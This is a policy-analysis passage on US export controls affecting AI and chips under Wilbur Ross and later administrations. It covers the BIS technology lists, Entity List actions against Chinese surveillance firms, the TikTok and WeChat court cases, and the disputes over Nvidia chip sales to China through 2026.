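| AI | 1 | Geospatial imagery software |

The total is correct, but it is a poor measure of progress on the 2018 list. Almost two-thirds of the entries are chemicals, which were not among the 14 categories. The geospatial software is the only AI entry and the only one the department marked as unilateral. BIS adopted the other 36 under multilateral regimes, in some cases because the members had already agreed to them. The six controls announced that month, for example, came from a Wassenaar meeting in December 2019. Two of those six, the mask software and the wafer technology, probably mattered more to AI than the geospatial software did, because they are used to make advanced chips.

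### Was BIS too slow?

Rafaelof concluded in June 2021 that Commerce had "failed to carry out its responsibilities". BIS did not issue its first notice on foundational technologies until August 2020, two years after the law passed, and the notice named no particular technologies. Meanwhile, companies could freely export items that the government might later restrict, and the investment committee had no complete list to guide its screening. Foreign investors put just over $17 billion into American AI start-ups in 2019 and 2020.

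Jeremy Pelter responded for BIS that September. He told the commission, "I take your criticism to heart" (quoted in Export Compliance Daily, 2021), but said the bureau would not abandon its multilateral work to publish controls faster. In his written testimony, he argued that multilateral controls work best because foreign suppliers otherwise replace American ones, and that China was already a near-peer in many of the fields under review. He also said it is hard to write a precise control on a technology that exists mainly in theory.

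He was right about foreign suppliers, and the statute supports the preference for acting with allies. But section 1758 doesn't require BIS to wait for them. It allows interim controls, and its three-year clause plainly allows for the possibility that the United States may already be controlling a technology while a regime considers it. BIS did this for the geospatial software and could have done it for other technologies. Waiting was also a weak plan for technologies without an obvious link to weapons of mass destruction. Kevin Wolf, who had run export administration at Commerce under Obama, said in *Kevin Wolf Testimony* (2021) that, with rare exceptions, only the United States has broad legal authority to use export controls for more than traditional non-proliferation aims.

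In November 2021, the commission went further than its staff report and recommended that Congress create a group chaired by the defense secretary to identify the most sensitive technologies, Cotoia reported on JD Supra.

### Surveillance companies and Xinjiang

While BIS was still working out how to describe AI technologies, it restricted some of China's best-known AI companies through the Entity List. In October 2019 it added 28 Chinese organizations to the list for their part in the repression, mass detention and high-technology surveillance of Uyghurs, Kazakhs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang. Twenty were public security bodies in the region and eight were companies, including the facial recognition firms SenseTime, Megvii and Yitu, the speech recognition firm iFlytek, and the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua. As with Huawei, the interagency End-User Review Committee made the formal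 decision.

Listing companies avoided the problem of defining facial recognition software. An American supplier needed a licence to send SenseTime even an ordinary computer part, but could generally sell the same part to an unlisted Chinese company in the same business. Rafaelof argued that controls on the technology itself would be broader. The 2018 notice had included "faceprint and voiceprint technologies", but by June 2021 the Commerce Control List still did not cover the newer types of surveillance software.

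The listed companies kept growing. Hikvision's revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to 64 billion in 2020 and 81 billion in 2021. SenseTime's rose from about 3 billion to 4.7 billion over the same period. They had large domestic markets, and the 2020 rule on foreign-made chips applied to Huawei but not to them.

Raising money became harder for the companies. Megvii let its application for a Hong Kong share listing lapse in 2020. SenseTime postponed its own listing in December 2021 after the Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, but completed it within weeks. The Treasury's ban was separate from the Entity List, so the list did not cause all of the financial damage. The policy was also meant to keep American technology out of the surveillance of Xinjiang, and sales figures don't show how much of that technology the police lost.

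### Promoting AI and the standards problem

The administration was also trying to promote American AI. On 11 February 2019 Trump signed an executive order launching the American AI Initiative, under which federal agencies were to prioritize AI research, make more government data and computing power available to researchers, and train workers. The order also called for protecting critical AI technologies "from acquisition by strategic competitors and adversarial nations".

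The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards and measurement agency in Ross's department, had to plan how the government would take part in writing technical standards for AI. The plan, published in August 2019, named nine areas that needed standards, including terminology, data, performance testing, safety and trustworthiness. It urged agencies to coordinate their work, fund research on measuring trustworthiness and engage with other countries. It relied on voluntary standards written mainly by industry.

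The Huawei listing kept American companies out of some of the meetings where industry writes technical standards. Engineers from competing companies exchange technical details in standards bodies, and Huawei's engineers attended many of them. If an American engineer explained an unpublished design there, the company might be exporting technology to Huawei without a licence. Some companies therefore told their staff to say nothing or stay away, which left more of the discussion to Huawei.

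Congress had foreseen this difficulty in section 1758, which lets the commerce secretary exempt contributions to standards bodies from licensing, but that exemption did not apply to the Entity List. In June 2020, 13 months after listing Huawei, BIS allowed companies to share less sensitive technology with it to develop standards. The rule did not cover other listed companies, so the same uncertainty remained for meetings with SenseTime or Hikvision until BIS extended the rule in September 2022.

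### From AI methods to chips

In a May 2022 proposed rule on marine toxins, BIS gave up the distinction between emerging and foundational technologies. It would call both "section 1758 technologies", because trying to tell them apart had delayed controls.

A much larger change came on 7 October 2022, when the Biden administration restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The 2018 notice had listed AI chipsets last among its 11 examples of AI technology. Chips suit export controls much better than neural networks or reinforcement learning because officials can set a performance threshold and inspect shipments, and few companies can make the most advanced ones. In 2020, Viski and colleagues had identified chipmaking equipment as one of the few dual-use goods that were not widely available, but they expected controls on chips to become less effective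 over time and to need allied support. Washington acted first and persuaded Japan and the Netherlands to restrict equipment the following year, nearly the reverse of the order Pelter had defended.

The administration added two more rules on 2 December 2024 to limit China's ability to produce its own advanced chips, the law firm Morrison Foerster (2024) explained. One extended American controls on foreign-made goods to more of Huawei's emerging supply network, according to Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance*.

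In its last week, in January 2025, the Biden administration also tried to control AI models directly. BIS issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most advanced models, meaning the numbers a model learns in training, which anyone with suitable computers can use to run it. The rule applied to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and exempted those whose developers had published the weights. This threshold was far more precise than anything in the 2018 notice, but the exemption meant that the older problem of open publication remained. The rule also rationed AI chips among countries, and companies had until 15 May to comply with most of it. Two days before that deadline, Trump's Commerce Department announced it would rescind the whole rule and not enforce it. The controls on chip exports to China remained, and by 2026 the main dispute was over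 which chips American companies should be allowed to sell there.

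## Ross's public reasons for the controls and how they held up

Ross defended export controls most fully in two speeches to exporters at BIS's annual conferences in May 2018 and July 2019. He gave four reasons, and a reader can accept some and reject others.

### Four reasons for restricting exports

Ross said in 2019 that "economic security is essential to national security." In both speeches he discussed export controls alongside the tariffs on steel and aluminium, which the department had also justified on national security grounds. He told the 2019 audience that American steel mills were running at 81.8 per cent of capacity, up from 74 per cent in 2017.

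The claim is partly true, because no country can equip an army for long without an industrial base. But it sets no limit on which industries count as security matters. In early 2018 Jim Mattis, then defense secretary, commented on the steel and aluminium findings and agreed that unfair trade could erode American industry. But he put military demand at about 3 per cent of American production and did not think imports prevented the Pentagon from getting the metal it needed. If steel counts as a security matter on those figures, almost any large industry could too.

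Ross's reason most specific to China was its policy of military-civil fusion. He said in 2019 that the boundary between civilian and military technology was narrowing, and that China's pursuit of American technology for its military "cannot be tolerated". He had not mentioned the policy a year earlier, when his 2018 speech dealt with Made in China 2025, Beijing's plan for advanced manufacturing, and the "unfair advantage" that China gained by acquiring technology illicitly. Over 14 months, his public case had moved from industrial towards military competition.

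Military-civil fusion is a good reason to look beyond a Chinese customer's stated use for a product, but it does not show that any particular product reached the army. The closest the speech came to evidence of this was a figure on end-use checks, in which American officials verify what happened to exported goods. BIS had made more than 2,000 of these checks in over 65 countries since 2017, and about a quarter had either found a violation or failed to confirm compliance. Because the figure covers all those countries together and combines violations with unconfirmed cases, it cannot show how often Chinese civilian buyers passed goods to the military.

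Ross also told companies not to give up sensitive intellectual property or source code to enter a foreign market, no matter how much they could earn there. China required foreign companies in many industries to work through joint ventures with local partners, who could then learn how the products were made. A company that hands over a design gets the Chinese sales, but when a Chinese competitor appears, much of the harm falls on other American companies and perhaps the armed forces. This is Ross's best argument for government intervention, because it explains why companies would not protect the technology sufficiently by themselves. Export controls only partly solve the problem, though, since companies could legally hand over much know-how that was not on any control list.

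Finally, Ross wanted controls to hurt American companies as little as possible. In 2018 he spoke of a balance that would not "impede legitimate, healthy, and fair trade" or harm innovation. In 2019 he thanked exporters for defending the national interest "with the least damage necessary to your short-term revenues". He applied the same principle to Huawei licences.

### Where the reasons conflict

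Suppose a Chinese phone maker wants a memory chip that both an American and a South Korean company sell. BIS should refuse the American company a licence if any civilian sale might help the Chinese army, but should grant one if the aim is to protect American revenue, because the phone maker would otherwise buy the Korean chip and the army would be no worse off. Ross's reasons can't settle such a case unless BIS also knows whether the buyer can get an equivalent product elsewhere.

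The 2020 rules on foreign-made chips were one way to resolve this conflict. The department could restrict the buyer without favouring a foreign seller by requiring the Korean company to get a licence too. But this works only while foreign factories depend on American equipment, and the rules give those factories a reason to look for alternatives.

Economic security can also justify either blocking or allowing sales. Chip companies pay for research out of current sales, so blocking a large market weakens the industry that Ross wanted to strengthen, while selling into that market may help a future competitor. Ross tried to separate the two effects by warning against giving up intellectual property "for short-term gain". That distinction works well for a company that sells a design once, but less well for a chipmaker that loses a big market for a decade, because the lost revenue also reduces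 its long-term investment.

Of Ross's public reasons, the warning about market access was the least consistent with the administration's actions. While Ross told companies not to trade sensitive technology for Chinese business, Trump had helped ZTE during trade talks and promised easier sales to Huawei after meeting Xi. The cases differ, since a licence for a harmless component gives away no secrets. Still, executives could reasonably conclude that restrictions described as essential to security were negotiable if the trade deal was big enough.

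### The TikTok and WeChat orders

Courts rarely examine the reasons for export controls. ECRA exempts BIS's decisions from the ordinary judicial review of federal agencies, which leaves challengers mainly with constitutional arguments. Judges did examine Ross's reasons in 2020, when the administration used a different law against two Chinese apps, TikTok (ByteDance's video app) and WeChat (Tencent's messaging and payments app). In these cases, the administration was worried about Americans' data going to China, rather than American technology.

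On 6 August 2020 Trump signed two executive orders under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a 1977 law that lets a president block dealings with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency. Trump chose the two apps and gave Ross 45 days to specify which transactions to ban. Ross announced the prohibitions on 18 September:

- from 20 September, app stores could not distribute or update either app in the United States
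- from the same day, companies could not process American payments through WeChat or provide it with hosting and network services
- from 12 November, companies could not provide hosting and network services to TikTok

People who already had the apps could keep them, but WeChat would soon have worked badly or not at all, and so would TikTok from November. The department argued that both apps collected large amounts of personal data and that the Chinese government could make their owners hand it over.

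A group of American WeChat users sued in San Francisco, and on 19 September Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler blocked the WeChat prohibitions before they took effect. Many Chinese Americans had no practical substitute for the app, because China blocks most foreign services they could have used to reach relatives there. Beeler therefore treated the prohibitions as a serious restriction on speech, which the government had to justify by showing that it served an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. She accepted that China's conduct raised significant security concerns, but found "scant little evidence" that banning WeChat for everyone would address them. The government had narrower options, such as keeping the app off official devices. Her ruling was preliminary, and in October an appeals court refused to let the ban take effect while the case continued.

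The TikTok cases depended mainly on an exemption in the 1977 law. The exemption bars a president from using the law to regulate or prohibit, "directly or indirectly", the import or export of informational materials such as films, photographs and publications. Congress added it in 1988 and broadened it in 1994 so that embargoes would not stop the exchange of ideas.

Ross postponed TikTok's removal from app stores by a week, at Trump's direction, while Oracle and Walmart negotiated for a stake in the company. On 27 September, hours before the new deadline, Judge Carl Nichols in Washington blocked the removal. Nichols, whom Trump had appointed, found that the exemption probably covered indirect bans like this one, which would have cut off videos by cutting off business services. The government had argued that it was regulating only the services. It also relied on an exception for material covered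 by espionage law, but Nichols thought it implausible that this described what people post on TikTok.

Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked the November restrictions on 30 October, in a suit by three people who made a living from TikTok videos. She relied on the same exemption and noted that the government had described the threat in hypothetical terms. Nichols also blocked the restrictions in December, adding that the department had probably acted arbitrarily by failing to consider obvious alternatives to a ban.

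President Joe Biden revoked both of Trump's orders in June 2021, and the department withdrew Ross's prohibitions. WeChat remained available in the United States. In April 2024, Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business or lose access to app stores and hosting, the services Ross had tried to cut off. The Supreme Court upheld the law unanimously on 17 January 2025, accepting the government's concern about China's access to data on some 170 million American users. TikTok went offline for less than a day that weekend. Trump, back in office, repeatedly delayed enforcement until a deal closed in January 2026. The deal put the American business into a joint venture in which Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15 per cent, and ByteDance keeps 19.9 per cent.

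Ross's concern about data therefore held up better than his orders did. The Supreme Court's decision does not mean that the judges were wrong in 2020, because the law they were applying exempted informational materials and the department had produced little evidence for a complete ban. By 2025 Congress had authorized a ban, which ByteDance could avoid by selling TikTok.

### Ross's own ties to China

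Ross's business interests gave critics another reason to doubt him on China. In 2018 Forbes reported that for most of his first year in office he kept stakes in companies partly owned by the Chinese government. In late 2020 Foreign Policy reported that Chinese corporate records listed him as a director of an investment joint venture until January 2019. The venture's partners were Invesco, which had bought WL Ross & Co in 2006, and an arm of the state-owned power company Huaneng. If the records were right, Ross held the seat for nearly two years as secretary, including the whole of the ZTE dispute.

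Ross responded to the wider criticism of his finances by saying he had made honest mistakes. In July 2018 the Office of Government Ethics warned him that his failure to sell some assets on time had created the potential for a serious criminal violation. Ross called the errors inadvertent and promised to sell all his shares and put the money in Treasury securities. In February 2019 the office refused to certify his financial disclosure because he had reported selling bank shares that he still owned. He said he had believed they were sold and that he was committed to following his ethics agreement. Both replies came before the report about the joint venture, so neither deals with the board seat.

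Ross's listing as a company director appears to have damaged his authority more than it affected his decisions. He was telling American companies to give up Chinese revenue for national security, and they had reason to expect that he had first cut his own business ties. His decisions do not suggest that the seat made him lenient. By his own account, he imposed a harsher penalty on ZTE in April 2018 than his staff had recommended. A director's name in a corporate register also does not prove that he attended meetings or was paid, and a company can be slow to record a resignation.

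Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary since February 2025, has faced a similar complaint. CBS News' *Lutnick should have prevented the diversion of sensitive Nvidia AI chips* reported in November 2026 that critics were asking whether his ties to Chinese companies and friendship with Jensen Huang had weakened oversight of Nvidia's sales. Cantor Fitzgerald, the investment bank Lutnick ran before taking office, held about $1.2 billion in Nvidia stock when Trump nominated him. Lutnick handed the bank to his sons. The bank has since worked with data centre companies in Southeast Asia that serve Chinese clients, according to a New York Times investigation that Stanciuc (2026) describes in *Bessent on AI chip curbs*.

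### Ross on chips and China since 2021

Ross published a memoir, *Risks and Returns*, in 2024. Its subtitle presents it as advice on success in business and life, and Trump makes only one brief appearance in the first 200 pages, according to the Washington Examiner's *In his memoir, former Secretary of Commerce Wilbur Ross explains why*. Ross has discussed chips more directly in interviews.

In April 2025, the Trump administration restricted sales to China of the H20, an AI chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. Nvidia expected to lose $5.5 billion. When Forbes (2025) asked Ross about the decision, he called it "a whole complicated issue" and talked about the trade war instead, without saying whether China should be able to buy the chip. He said the United States would have to make concessions to get any from China, and should decide in advance how to punish Beijing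 for breaking a deal. He believed China had never lived up to the trade agreement it made during Trump's first term.

The interviewer then asked whether Trump was using semiconductors to get China to negotiate. Ross replied that every trade discussion becomes a negotiation, which was "not only appropriate, it's inevitable". In 2018 he had insisted that the ZTE penalty was separate from trade. The two positions are compatible if he meant chip tariffs rather than export controls, but the question followed a discussion of the H20, and he did not distinguish between them.

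Ross also argued that the United States could do China more harm than China could do in return. By his reasoning, China's economy was two-thirds the size of America's, so a dollar of lost exports would hurt it one and a half times as much. China also bought less from the United States than it sold there, so it would run out of American goods to tax. This reasoning may be a fair guide to tariffs, but it is of little use for products that a buyer cannot replace. American parts had been a modest share of the value of ZTE's business, yet losing them stopped the company within weeks.

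China used the same kind of leverage with rare earths, metals needed for magnets, missiles and some chipmaking. It has about 90 per cent of the world's capacity to refine them. By October 2025 Ross had recognised the danger. He told Roytburg (2025), in *‘Rare earths are a very useful weapon for China’*, that Beijing was getting "a pretty good bang for the buck" by giving up a little revenue. He expected shortages to start affecting American industry within six to 12 months unless tensions eased.

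Ross called China's export licences for rare earths a "disguised rationing system" because officials could slow approvals without announcing a ban. He was right about how licensing can work, but the description also fits the American system, which Washington had used against Chinese companies for years before China learned to use the same method. BIS decides applications in confidence, and under its rules for Huawei it could vary the flow of American goods from month to month without changing the published policy.

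In the same interview, Ross warned against a complete embargo on advanced AI chips. It "could very well be interpreted as an act of war", he said, and China might respond by blockading Taiwan, where TSMC makes more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips. A blockade would certainly be catastrophic for the chip supply. But the United States had blocked sales of its best AI chips to China since 2022, and China had responded with economic measures such as the rare-earth licences. This history suggests that Beijing would probably answer somewhat tighter chip controls the same way, although a ban on chips of every kind would be a much bigger step.

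In a separate interview with Forbes that spring, Ross said the cheap, standard chips used in cars were "not necessarily of military significance". That distinction makes the argument about military-civil fusion more workable, because officials can concentrate on the few products that matter most to an army. He also described himself as "the big proponent of the CHIPS Act", the law that subsidises American chip factories. Members of Congress introduced the original bill while he was in office, but Biden did not sign the act that funded the subsidies until August 2022. Ross thought subsidies alone would not make the country self-sufficient, so he also wanted tariffs on imported chips, increasing over the two or three years it takes to build a factory.

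On 2 December 2026, Ross argued against loosening the restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, saying that doing so would have "severe" consequences and that China was "relentless" in its push to dominate the industry (Bennett 2026, *US could face 'severe' consequences in China's 'relentless' push for chip dominance*). This is consistent with his warning about an embargo if he wants to keep strong controls without cutting China off entirely.

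Ross was speaking during a dispute over whether the Commerce Department had already approved too many chip exports. Since January 2026 BIS had been willing to consider sales of Nvidia's H200, a powerful but older AI chip, case by case. By 11 May it had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, about a quarter of the number requested, according to a congressional report covered in PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). Not all of those approvals led to sales. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the H200 to China, and the administration restricted Chinese companies' remote use of more advanced chips in foreign data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent thought the existing rules were sufficient if the government enforced them, but congressional leaders wanted a new law. Their plan would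 ban sales of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). On 3 December Huang told senators, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," but maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls, according to Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026). Ross's warning the day before put him closer to Congress than to those who wanted more sales, but a stricter licensing policy would not stop smugglers, because they don't apply for licences.

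Ross's concern is which country has the best technology and what its armed forces could do with it. He did not mention AI in the 2018 or 2019 speech. In the 2025 interviews he discussed chips as military goods, industrial products and subjects for negotiation, but did not mention that advanced AI might cause accidents, help criminals or escape human control. His December 2026 warning was also about Chinese access to chips.
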